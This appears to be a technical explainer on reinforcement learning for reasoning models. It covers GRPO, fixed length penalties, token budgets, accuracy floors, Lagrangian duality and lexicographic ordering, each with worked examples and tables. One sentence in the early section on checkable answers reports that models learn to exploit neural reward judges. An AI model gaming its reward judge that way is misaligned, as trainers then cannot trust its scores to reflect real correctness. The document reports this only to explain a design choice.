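# Token budgets, constraints and adaptive penalties for reasoning length in reinforcement learning

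## How reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and short reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers measure the trace's length in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time. They train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Accuracy and trace length usually both rise during this training. Longer traces take more computing time, and the total work grows faster than the length because the computation compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

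The common way to discourage long reasoning is to subtract a small penalty from the reward for each token. This penalty, fixed in advance, sets how much brevity counts relative to correctness. If it is too large, the model learns to give short wrong answers. Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a fixed penalty, including token budgets, limits on average length and minimum levels of accuracy.

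Some of the length is waste. In their survey *Don't Overthink It*, Yue, Du and colleagues (2025) note that reasoning models often write a full trace for questions as simple as "What is 2 + 3?" and that they fall into loops of checking and rechecking. Researchers call this overthinking. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, conclude from a range of studies that very long traces do not consistently improve accuracy and that the best length differs from task to task. A single penalty per token is therefore an awkward tool.

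### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a computer can score mathematics and programming problems without a human judge. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a widely copied way to do this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a mathematics problem, the model must give its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a rule compares it with the known solution. For a programming problem, the system runs the code against test cases. In the simplest version, a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. DeepSeek added a second reward for placing the reasoning between the proper tags. It did not use a neural network to judge reasoning tasks because it found that models learn to exploit such judges in large training runs.

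This reward depends only on the final answer and the format. Digressions and backtracking in a trace do not reduce the reward if the answer is correct.

The usual measure of success is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled response is correct. Zhu and Li treat it as equivalent to accuracy and distinguish it from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Evaluators often estimate pass@1 by averaging over several responses to each question. This helps on small tests such as AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition used throughout this literature. It has only 30 questions, so with one sample each, a single lucky answer raises the score by more than three points. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was not fine-tuned on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% pass@1 on AIME 2024 during training, while its responses grew steadily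 longer.

### One training step with four responses

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm, and most work on trace length builds on it. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, normally trains a second network to estimate how well a response will do. GRPO drops that network and compares several responses to the same question.

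Take a group of four. (DeepSeek sampled 16 per question for R1-Zero.) Responses A and B are correct, C and D are wrong, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the mean, is also 0.5. Each response then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Responses A and B get an advantage of +1, and C and D get −1. The update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces unnecessary steps in A as much as the step that solved the problem.

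For each token the algorithm computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. It then maximises

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where the clip replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. This removes the gain from pushing a probability too far in the favoured direction in one step. GRPO averages these terms over the tokens of each response, and then over the responses in the group. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

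Because advantages are relative, the effect of a reward depends on the other rewards in its group. With three correct responses and one wrong, the standard deviation is 0.43, and each correct response gets an advantage of +0.58 while the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four responses are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, so they remove the division. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without the division, questions with a few correct answers among many wrong ones count for less, though they may be valuable to learn from.

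### Why traces grow

Responses grow longer partly because of the reward. If longer traces reach the right answer more often, training favours them even when the reward doesn't include length. The choice of training questions also has a large effect on length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the responses of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model lengthened when the training data included a set of harder mathematics problems and collapsed in length without that set. The limit on response length matters too. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

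The way GRPO averages over tokens may also make responses longer. Suppose that wrong response C runs to 2,000 tokens and wrong response D to 6,000. Both have an advantage of −1, but GRPO divides by the length of each response, so each token in D is pushed down a third as much as each token in C. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this weaker penalty per token lets wrong answers grow, while among correct answers the same division favours the short ones. When they removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, in a version they call Dr. GRPO, wrong responses stopped getting progressively longer and accuracy held up.

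*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) disputes the dilution mechanism. A longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor, so the dilution is less simple than it looks. The paper derives the effect differently but reaches the same conclusion, that negative advantages encourage longer responses and positive advantages encourage shorter ones.

Dividing by response length cannot fully explain why traces grow, because they also grow without it. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, gives every token in the group equal weight instead of averaging within each response. In the DAPO runs that *Re²* (2026) describes, traces grew steadily, with more self-reflection, error correction and changes of strategy. Wrong traces were noticeably longer than correct ones, and many of them were attempts to fix a flawed beginning.

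Responses also grow longer on questions the model can already answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, set aside questions that the model solved on every attempt at the start of training. By the formula above, such questions have zero advantages, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Responses to them still lengthened, on both training and test questions. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more frequent on easy and hard questions together. The researchers concluded that habits learned on hard problems spill over to easy ones because the same parameters handle both. It seems hard to dispute that training on other questions caused the lengthening. But the analysis used GRPO with its division by length, so some of what spilled over may be the bias from that division rather than useful caution.

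Responses do not always lengthen during training. Liu, Yin and colleagues also compared GRPO with a related algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), changing only the loss function. Responses lengthened under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. They attribute the shrinkage to clipping, which discards more of the wrong responses than of the correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the updates, and for these the division by length favours shorter responses. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), median response length fell during the training of two other models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, perhaps because shorter responses were more likely to finish within the token limit. It is therefore worth checking whether responses are growing or shrinking before adding a length penalty.

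### The fixed length penalty

The simplest way to discourage long traces changes the reward before GRPO sees it:

R = r − βL

Here r is the reward for correctness, L is the length in tokens, and β is a fixed weight that the trainer picks before training. At β = 0.0001, the penalty for ten thousand tokens equals the reward for a correct answer. The table below applies this penalty to the group of four, using illustrative lengths.

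| Response | Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Reward after penalty | Advantage after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 1,000 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.9 | +1.13 |
| B | correct | 3,000 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.7 | +0.81 |
| C | wrong | 2,000 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.2 | −0.64 |
| D | wrong | 6,000 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.6 | −1.29 |

Correct answers still score higher than incorrect ones, but training now favours A over B and discourages D more than C. This is the intended result when the length penalty is small and the group contains both correct and incorrect answers. It is less desirable when all four answers are correct, because their rewards then differ only by length and the longer answers receive negative advantages.

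Two early designs kept the fixed weight but measured length relative to other responses to the same question. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) scaled each response's length between the shortest and longest in its group, favouring short correct answers and penalising long wrong ones. Training began without a length term, then held its weight constant. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) gave wrong answers no reward and reduced the reward for each correct answer according to its length relative to the other correct ones. The trainer sets the strength of this reduction with a fixed parameter α, where 0 ≤ α < 1.

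The penalty weight, however, sets only how much each token reduces the reward. A trainer is likely to care about the resulting length and accuracy, which are known only at the end of the run. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that a fixed penalty makes training optimise a substitute for the task reward, and that its weight often needs retuning for each new setting. A penalty that suits a wordy model early in training may be too strong once the model has stopped wasting tokens.

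### Five alternatives

Alternatives to a fixed penalty on length let the user set a quantity that is easier to interpret, such as a token count or a minimum accuracy. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) adds the instruction "Think for n tokens" to the prompt and trains the model to comply. LACONIC constrains average length, while *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) minimises length while keeping accuracy above a floor. These two constraints are closely related ways of stating the trade-off between length and accuracy. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) keeps a penalty but raises its weight while accuracy is high and lowers it when accuracy drops. Hard caps stop generation at a set token count, and ThinkPrune, cited by Gao and colleagues, tightens such a cap as training proceeds.

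| Formulation | What training optimises | What it limits | Who sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget in the prompt | Correctness and closeness to the requested length | Length of each response | The user, in the prompt |
| Constraint on average length | Task reward | Average length over many responses | The trainer, before training |
| Accuracy floor | Length, which it minimises | Accuracy, from below | The trainer, before training |
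| Penalty that varies | Task reward minus a length penalty | Nothing outright | The trainer sets a reference accuracy; the weight then adjusts itself |
| Hard cap | Task reward | Length of every response, absolutely | The trainer, for the whole run or stage by stage |

Constraints and weights are more similar than they appear in the table. LACONIC enforces its budget by subtracting a length penalty from the reward, much as a fixed-penalty method does, but it raises the penalty's weight when average length exceeds the budget and lowers it when average length falls below. So a constraint does not automatically put correctness ahead of length at any given step. Whether it does depends on how large the weight can become and which responses are penalized.

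Putting correctness ahead of brevity can mean that every correct response, however long, earns a higher reward than every wrong one. It can also mean that the trained model's pass@1 should not fall as its reasoning traces get shorter. A method can meet the first condition and still lose accuracy. Arora and Zanette's reward ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, yet their 7-billion-parameter model lost about 1% in accuracy on the MATH benchmark while using 30% fewer tokens. An accuracy floor targets the trained model's accuracy directly, but it can protect accuracy only where someone measures it.

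## Choosing whether length or accuracy is the constraint

A trainer who does not want to guess a penalty weight can limit average length, as Liu and colleagues do in LACONIC, or set a minimum accuracy, as Gao and colleagues do. The theory behind both choices, which is older than language models, explains why a constraint and a penalty can lead to the same model and when they lead to different ones.

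### Constrained Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each action. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) define these terms for a language model in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token, and the model receives a reward of 1 at the end if the answer is correct. The policy is the model itself, and its expected reward is its pass@1.

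A constrained Markov decision process has several rewards. One is the objective, and each of the others must reach a threshold. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the example of a robot that must maintain a success rate while running cheaply and smoothly. For reasoning length, the extra reward is a cost of one per token. Write A(π) for the accuracy of policy π and L(π) for its average length. The length-limited problem is then

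maximise A(π) subject to L(π) ≤ B

and the problem with an accuracy floor is

minimise L(π) subject to A(π) ≥ C.

Both A and L are averages over prompts and over the model's random choices, so neither inequality limits any single response.

### Why a weight and a constraint share an optimum

The Lagrangian moves the constraint into the objective:

A(π) + λ(B − L(π)), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the penalty per token. Since λB is the same for every policy, the best policy at a given λ maximises A(π) − λL(π), which is the same objective as the fixed length penalty with λ in place of β.

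Getting from a penalty to a constraint takes one line. Suppose a policy with accuracy A* and average length L* maximises A(π) − βL(π) for some positive β. Then every other policy satisfies

A(π) ≤ A* + β(L(π) − L*).

A policy no longer than L* therefore cannot be more accurate than A*, so the penalised optimum solves the length-limited problem with B = L*. By the same inequality, a policy at least as accurate as A* cannot be shorter than L*, so the penalised optimum also solves the floor problem with C = A*. Neither result depends on the shape of the trade-off. Hugh Everett showed in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* that, for arbitrary functions, any solution found with multipliers solves the corresponding constrained problem, though multipliers may not find a solution to every such problem.

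Going from a constraint to a penalty is harder, because a given budget might have no matching weight. For any λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least the accuracy of the constrained optimum, since that optimum meets the budget and the term λ(B − L) is then zero or more. The dual problem looks for the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. The distance between the lowest bound and the true optimum is the duality gap. If the gap is zero and λ* gives the lowest bound, the constrained optimum π* satisfies

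A(π*) ≤ A(π*) + λ*(B − L(π*)) ≤ lowest bound = A(π*).

All of these must be equal, so π* maximises A(π) − λ*L(π), and λ* is the matching weight. The equality also means that λ*(B − L(π*)) is zero, so either the policy uses the whole budget or the weight is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero under three conditions. The rewards must be bounded, some policy must satisfy every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the set of policies must include every possible random rule for choosing actions. The result is not obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. The proof instead uses the fact that, for the best policies at any two budgets, a third policy visits states and actions in exactly the averaged proportions. This policy achieves the average of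 the two accuracies at the average of the two lengths. The best accuracy is therefore a concave function of the budget, which together with Slater's condition makes the duality gap zero.

The theorem covers tasks that run forever with discounted rewards. But the mixing argument also applies to responses of limited length, because a policy can in effect choose between two plans at random at the start.

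Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint strictly, is easier to meet with a token budget than with an accuracy floor. Almost any budget meets it, because a model can always answer immediately. An accuracy floor meets it only if some policy exceeds the floor, and a trainer may not know before training whether one does.

A neural network cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if it can come within ε of any policy, the loss from solving the dual problem grows at most in proportion to ε. Their method also assumes that reinforcement learning gets close to the best policy for each multiplier. They tested it on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when they solved for the best policy exactly. It shrank more slowly when they took a single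 gradient step per update, and it grew when the policy's representation was coarser. Training a language model on noisy samples is much more like taking single gradient steps than solving for the best policy exactly. The equivalence therefore applies to optimal solutions, and two actual training runs may produce different policies.

### When the frontier is not concave

The frontier is the best accuracy available at each average length. Suppose that on some task a model can write either short traces of 1,000 tokens, which are right 60% of the time, or long traces of 5,000 tokens, which are right 80% of the time. Under an average budget of 3,000 tokens, its best accuracy is 70%, which it reaches by writing long traces on half its attempts and short traces on the other half.

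The matching weight is 0.05 per thousand tokens. At that weight, the short habit scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and the long one scores 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, as does every mixture of the two. The short habit scores higher if the weight is slightly larger, and the long one if it is slightly smaller. So even at the right weight, maximising the penalised reward does not single out the policy that meets the budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* reaches the same conclusion from a two-state example in which only a random policy is optimal.

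If we add a third habit, with 3,000 tokens and 65% accuracy, it lies below the straight line between the other two, so the frontier of unmixed habits is no longer concave. The third habit scores 0.50 at a weight of 0.05, and at that and every other weight one of its neighbours scores higher. If training can produce only pure habits, the third is the best that fits the budget, but training with a length penalty will never produce it. *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, a reply to Everett, discusses this kind of case. Each multiplier gives a solution, but according to the letter there appears to be no way to combine those solutions into even a reasonable approximation of the answer.

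Mixing solves the problem in theory, and little of it is needed. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy with no randomness, so a single length limit requires at most one extra action. A language model samples its tokens, so it could mix by making one early choice between working the problem out and just answering. However, gradient training may not settle on the right proportions, and a user who asks only one question gets one of the two behaviors rather than their average.

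*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the zero-gap theorem to argue that constrained problems are harder than ordinary reinforcement learning only because the multipliers must be found, not because the problems are non-concave in the policy. The two practical difficulties here are therefore finding the multiplier and staying at the intended point when several policies tie. Methods that adjust the multiplier during training address both.

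### The same three settings on an easy and a hard task

If a weight, a budget and a floor can all pick out the same policy, it may seem not to matter which one the trainer sets. It matters as soon as the task changes. Let x be the trace length in thousands of tokens, and suppose accuracy follows these curves:

easy task: 0.9 − 0.5e^(−x)

hard task: 0.9 − 0.8e^(−x/4)

Both curves are concave and approach 0.9 without reaching it. With a weight of 0.05 per thousand tokens, the best length is where the curve's slope falls to 0.05. On the easy task, the slope is 0.5e^(−x), which equals 0.05 at x = ln 10, or 2,303 tokens, where accuracy is 0.85. On the hard task, the slope is 0.2e^(−x/4), which equals 0.05 at x = 4 ln 4, or 5,545 tokens, where accuracy is 0.70.

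On the easy task, a trainer could have reached the same result with a budget of 2,303 tokens or an accuracy floor of 0.85. The three settings produce very different models when applied unchanged to the hard task.

| Setting | Easy task | Hard task | Matching weight on the hard task, per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.05 | 2,303 tokens, accuracy 0.85 | 5,545 tokens, accuracy 0.70 | 0.05 |
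| Budget of 2,303 tokens | 2,303 tokens, accuracy 0.85 | 2,303 tokens, accuracy 0.45 | 0.112 |
| Floor of 0.85 | 2,303 tokens, accuracy 0.85 | about 11,090 tokens, accuracy 0.85 | 0.0125 |

A length limit gives the budget priority over accuracy. LACONIC maximises task reward only among policies that fit the budget. On the hard task, the budget lowers accuracy by 40 points, and the resulting policy is still a correct solution to the constrained problem. An accuracy floor gives correctness priority in the same way. The policy meets the floor by using more tokens, here almost five times as many on the hard task as on the easy one.

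The fixed weight falls between the two. In this example it preserves accuracy on the hard task far better than the budget does, because it lets length grow where extra tokens still raise accuracy a lot. This is evidence against the general claim that constraints are safer than weights. The budget can also waste tokens. If a trainer tuned it on the hard task, at 5,545 tokens, and then applied it to the easy one, the model would use all 5,545 to reach an accuracy of 0.898. With the fixed weight, it would stop at 2,303 tokens with an accuracy of 0.85.

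These figures treat each task as its own training run. Liu and colleagues instead apply the budget to the average over all prompts, so that olympiad problems can take more tokens than simple arithmetic. In an equal mix of the two tasks, an average budget of 3,924 tokens gives the same allocation as the weight of 0.05, with 2,303 tokens on easy questions and 5,545 on hard ones, and average accuracy is 0.775. A separate limit of 3,924 tokens on each task would give an accuracy of 0.89 on the easy one and 0.60 on the hard one, an average of 0.745. An average budget therefore restricts hard questions much less, as long as the training mix resembles the questions that users will ask. If the mix becomes harder, the same budget leaves fewer tokens for every question.

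Averaging weakens a floor in a similar way. A floor of 0.85 on the average accuracy of the mix can be met with the fewest tokens, about 6,215 on average, by scoring 0.88 on the easy task and 0.82 on the hard one. Separate floors of 0.85 would require about 6,697. The average floor saves tokens by allowing lower accuracy on the hard questions, so a trainer who cares about those needs a separate floor for them.

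### What strict priority would require

With an accuracy floor, training can still trade away any accuracy above the floor for shorter outputs. A stricter rule, called lexicographic priority, would compare policies by accuracy first and use length only to break ties.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines lexicographic optimality by filtering policies in stages. The first stage keeps the policies with the highest value on the most important objective, and each later stage keeps the best of the remaining policies on the next objective. A version with tolerances keeps every policy within ε of the best at each stage.

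In the two-task example, every extra token adds a little accuracy, so strict priority would never use length to break a tie, and the model would write until it reached the system's maximum length. A tolerance of 0.05 gives 2,303 and 11,090 tokens, the same as the floor of 0.85, but only because the best possible accuracy is 0.9 on both tasks. On a task where the model could reach 0.95, the floor would let accuracy fall by ten points, while the tolerance would let it fall only to 0.90. If the model could reach only 0.80, the floor would be impossible to meet, while the tolerance would let accuracy fall to 0.75.

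Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy in advance, so a tolerance measured from it is hard to apply. In *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead measure the allowed drop in accuracy from a frozen reference model, which gives a floor that a trainer can compute.

A small enough weight on length can also give accuracy strict priority. Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each token of reasoning. They prove that if the set of available policies is finite, then for every γ close enough to 1 the best policy has the highest accuracy and, among the most accurate, the shortest average successful response. Their illustration compares policies that always succeed with a quicker, less reliable one. If a reliable policy takes three or four steps with equal chance, and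 the quick one takes two steps and succeeds 90% of the time, the reliable policy earns a higher expected reward only if γ is above about 0.932.

The same reasoning works for a penalty subtracted from the reward. Suppose any two policies of different accuracy differ by at least 0.001, and no response exceeds 32,000 tokens. Then a weight below 0.001/32, or about 0.00003 per thousand tokens, can never make a less accurate policy the best one. This limit is 1,600 times smaller than the weight in the example above. How close γ must be to 1, or how small the weight must be, depends on the smallest nonzero difference in accuracy between policies, which a trainer cannot observe.

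Ayoub and colleagues conclude that accuracy and length do not conflict until responses fall below some problem-specific length. They report that discounting substantially shortened responses on mathematics benchmarks while matching the pass@1 of undiscounted training. This is plausible for a model that overthinks, since its accuracy curve is flat or even falling at long lengths and strict priority then removes only tokens that don't improve accuracy. The exponential curves above have no flat stretch, so strict priority saves nothing on a task like that.

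Training directly for a lexicographic order has its own problems. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to the values of the states that follow it. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this equation does not apply to the few earlier lexicographic methods. Those methods were heuristics without guarantees, and some failed even to reach the goal state.

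The order is much easier to impose on a group of sampled responses. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) ranks all correct responses above all incorrect ones and gives incorrect responses no credit for being short. It then sorts the correct responses into bins by length, shortest first. With bins of 1,000 tokens, correct responses of 1,200 and 1,900 tokens fall into the same bin, and a reward model's preference decides which ranks higher. As with Arora and Zanette's reward, though, this ranking does not guarantee that the trained model stays as accurate.

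### Lexicographic distillation

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) use the order to choose a teacher. Working at the AI company Cohere, they started with a model of about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any token. They used reinforcement learning to train specialist copies, each for a different quality. A student copy then wrote its own answers to mathematics problems, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of a specialist.

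In the simpler of two experiments, the priorities were correctness, then reasoning quality as scored by another language model, then conciseness. The student wrote eight responses to each problem. Wrong responses went to the capability specialist, as did correct ones whose reasoning scored below the group's average. A response went to the conciseness specialist only if it passed both checks and was less concise than average. Responses that passed every check stayed essentially as they were. A further step, called projection, compared the chosen specialist's correction at each token with those of higher-priority specialists and removed any part that opposed theirs.

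The evaluation used three sets of competition problems. The conciseness score falls from 1 towards 0.5 as responses lengthen, reaching 0.75 at 16,384 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| Capability specialist | 0.744 | 0.770 | 0.796 |
| Conciseness specialist | 0.711 | 0.708 | 0.813 |
| Weighted rewards, equal weights | 0.559 | 0.640 | 0.886 |
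| Weighted rewards, 25 to 1 for correctness | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Weighted rewards, paid only for correct answers | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| Lexicographic distillation | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.798 |

Weighting the rewards equally cut the average response from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and lowered accuracy by 15 points. When correctness was weighted 25 times as heavily as each of the other rewards, responses averaged 13,300 tokens and accuracy recovered to slightly below the starting model's. In both runs, a short wrong answer still received the conciseness reward. Withholding the lower-priority rewards from wrong answers, while keeping the weights equal, raised accuracy to 0.734.

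That run is the fairest comparison for the lexicographic method, which is about one point more accurate at almost the same conciseness. The advantage may be real, since three training runs of the lexicographic method gave accuracies of 0.741, 0.745 and 0.751, but Jang and colleagues trained the alternative only once. Most of the shortening may also have little to do with conciseness training, because the capability specialist already scored 0.796 for conciseness without any reward for length itself, and the lexicographic student reached only 0.798. The student's accuracy also matches that of the specialist it copied. The experiment therefore shows that a student can keep a specialist's accuracy while becoming very slightly more concise.

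The other experiment used four specialists and five priorities, with conciseness last. Accuracy rose to 0.748. Projection seems to have mattered, since the student kept 91% of the best specialist's accuracy gain with it and 54% without it. When the researchers assigned specialists at random, accuracy fell below the starting model's. Answer checking and reasoning efficiency, the third and fourth priorities, ended slightly below where they started. Jang and colleagues call the method a local heuristic with no guarantee of reaching a lexicographic optimum, and warn that strict ordering can leave later specialists with too few responses, because a response reaches them only after passing every earlier check.

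## Checking that length cannot outrank a correct answer

Jang and colleagues put correctness first by choosing which specialist taught the student. Most methods rely on the reward alone, so a trainer needs a way to check whether a particular reward really favours correct answers. Three tests are useful:

- The ranking test: every correct response scores higher than every wrong one.
- The advantage test: no correct response gets a negative advantage, so training never directly pushes one down.
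- The accuracy test: the trained model is at least as accurate as it would have been without the length reward.

The ranking test requires only the reward formula and the maximum response length. The advantage test also requires the number of correct responses in a group, and the accuracy test requires a fully trained model.

### The largest safe weight

For the fixed penalty R = r − βL, the worst case is a correct response of the maximum length, L_max, against a wrong response of almost no length. The correct one scores 1 − βL_max and the wrong one about 0, so the reward passes the ranking test only if

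β < 1/L_max.

The weight must stay below 0.25 per thousand tokens when the maximum length is 4,000 tokens, and below about 0.031 when it is 32,000. The weight of 0.05 in the earlier two-task example would be too large for the 32,000-token maximum, because a correct answer of that length would score −0.6. Partial credit lowers the bound further. If a program that passes nine of ten test cases earns 0.9, it earns only 0.1 less than a correct program before the length penalty, so the largest safe weight is a tenth as large.

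LACONIC charges only for tokens beyond the budget B. Its clipped cost is (L − B)/B for a response longer than B and zero otherwise, and the multiplier λ sets how much the cost counts. A wrong response within the budget scores 0, while a correct response that exceeds it scores 1 − λ(L − B)/B. The correct one scores higher if λ < B/(L − B). Liu and colleagues take the worst case, in which L equals L_max, and derive a ceiling for the multiplier:

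Λ = B/(L_max − B).

If the multiplier equals this ceiling, a correct response of the maximum length ties with a short wrong one, so the multiplier should stay just below it. The ceiling for the 4,000-token maximum used in training is as follows.

| Budget | Ceiling on the multiplier | Largest penalty per thousand tokens over budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,500 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

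Clipping the cost allows a larger penalty per excess token than the 0.25 that an ordinary penalty permits. But the ceiling on the multiplier falls as the budget tightens, which is when the multiplier is most likely to need to rise. If the multiplier reaches the ceiling while responses are still too long, it cannot rise further to bring them within the budget. The convergence proof for LACONIC assumes that this does not happen. The ceiling therefore gives correct answers priority over the budget, which the constraint alone does not do. In experiments with a budget of 1,500 tokens, Liu and colleagues set the ceiling at 0.3 or 0.15, well below the limit of 0.6.

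A weight within the bound can still have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If every response in a group is correct, the fixed penalty gives each one an advantage of

−(L − mean length) / standard deviation of length.

The penalty weight cancels out, so a tiny penalty and a large one produce the same advantages. LACONIC's multiplier cancels the same way when all the responses are correct and at least one is over budget.

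This may help to explain the results when Liu and colleagues fixed the multiplier instead of letting it adjust. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and λ = 0.05, no correct response could lose more than 0.15 of its reward. Yet average pass@1 on four mathematics benchmarks was 41.5%, against 48.4% for GRPO without a length penalty. At λ = 0.001 it was 46.8%, and responses were hardly any shorter. That smaller drop could be noise, but the drop at λ = 0.05 is probably too large to be noise.

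### Rewards that only correct answers can earn

Penalising the length of every response has another flaw, which changing the penalty's weight cannot fix. If all the responses in a group are wrong, the shorter ones get positive advantages, so training makes short wrong answers more likely. A correctness-gated reward, such as Arora and Zanette's, prevents this by scoring every wrong response 0, whatever its length.

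Without a gate, if a group consists of two wrong responses, the shorter one gets an advantage of +1 even if it is shorter by just one token. The standard deviation is half the gap between the two rewards, so the advantages are +1 and −1 however small the gap is. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) discusses this case but presents a proof that the advantages in an all-wrong group grow without limit as the lengths converge, which seems too strong.

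Nor does a gate guarantee that a reward passes the ranking test. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, multiply an accuracy reward of 1 or 0 by a token reward. For a correct response of n tokens, the token reward is

min(1, cos(πn/2b) + 0.8) if n < b, and 0 otherwise,

where b is the median length of the correct responses in the group. They describe this as a strict hierarchy with correctness first and length second. However, a correct response at or above the median scores 0, exactly like a wrong one. This is not a slip in the formula, since Zheng and colleagues state the outcome in the text and argue that it gives training a sharper target.

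HMPO therefore fails the ranking test, because some correct responses score the same as wrong ones. Suppose six of ten responses are correct and all have different lengths. The three shortest correct ones earn between 0.8 and 1, while the three longest correct ones get the same negative advantage as the four wrong ones. If only one response is correct, its length is the median, so it scores 0 and the model learns nothing from solving the question. The reward is also less gradual than the cosine suggests. It stays at 1 up to about 87% of the median length, falls to 0.8 just below the median, and drops to 0 at the median.

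Even so, HMPO reduced accuracy only slightly. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model averaged 82.82% on five benchmarks before training and 82.80% after, while using 46% fewer tokens. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. The sum passes the ranking test because every correct response scores at least 1, but average accuracy was lower, at 80.83%, and the responses were slightly longer.

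That result is weak evidence against treating the ranking test as decisive. The comparison used step 16 for both versions, a checkpoint selected for the multiplied one, and changing only the constant 0.8 moved accuracy by up to three points. HMPO also depended on stopping early, because accuracy on AIME 2025 was nearly unchanged at step 16 but dropped sharply after step 20.

### When training pushes down correct answers

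*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes a gated reward that passed the ranking test and still went wrong. It was used to train the larger of the two Metis-1.6 models, which are small language models that one researcher built from scratch. A correct response scored 1 if it was no longer than the median correct response in its group, and 0.5 if it was longer. Wrong responses scored 0. The advantage was the reward minus the group mean, divided by a scale common to the whole batch.

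Let p be the solve rate, q the share of correct responses that count as short, and λ the discount for long ones, here 0.5. The mean reward is

p[q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)] = p[1 − λ(1 − q)].

A long correct response scores 1 − λ, so its advantage is negative when

p > (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − q)).

With λ = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. The table shows the advantages for a group of 16 responses before they are divided by the batch scale.

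| Correct responses | Mean reward | Short correct | Long correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.375 | +0.625 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 10 | 0.469 | +0.531 | +0.031 | −0.469 |
| 12 | 0.563 | +0.438 | −0.063 | −0.563 |
| 16 | 0.750 | +0.250 | −0.250 | – |

A smaller discount raises the threshold (to about 95% at λ = 0.1) but cannot remove it, because when every response in a group is correct, the longer ones still score below the mean.

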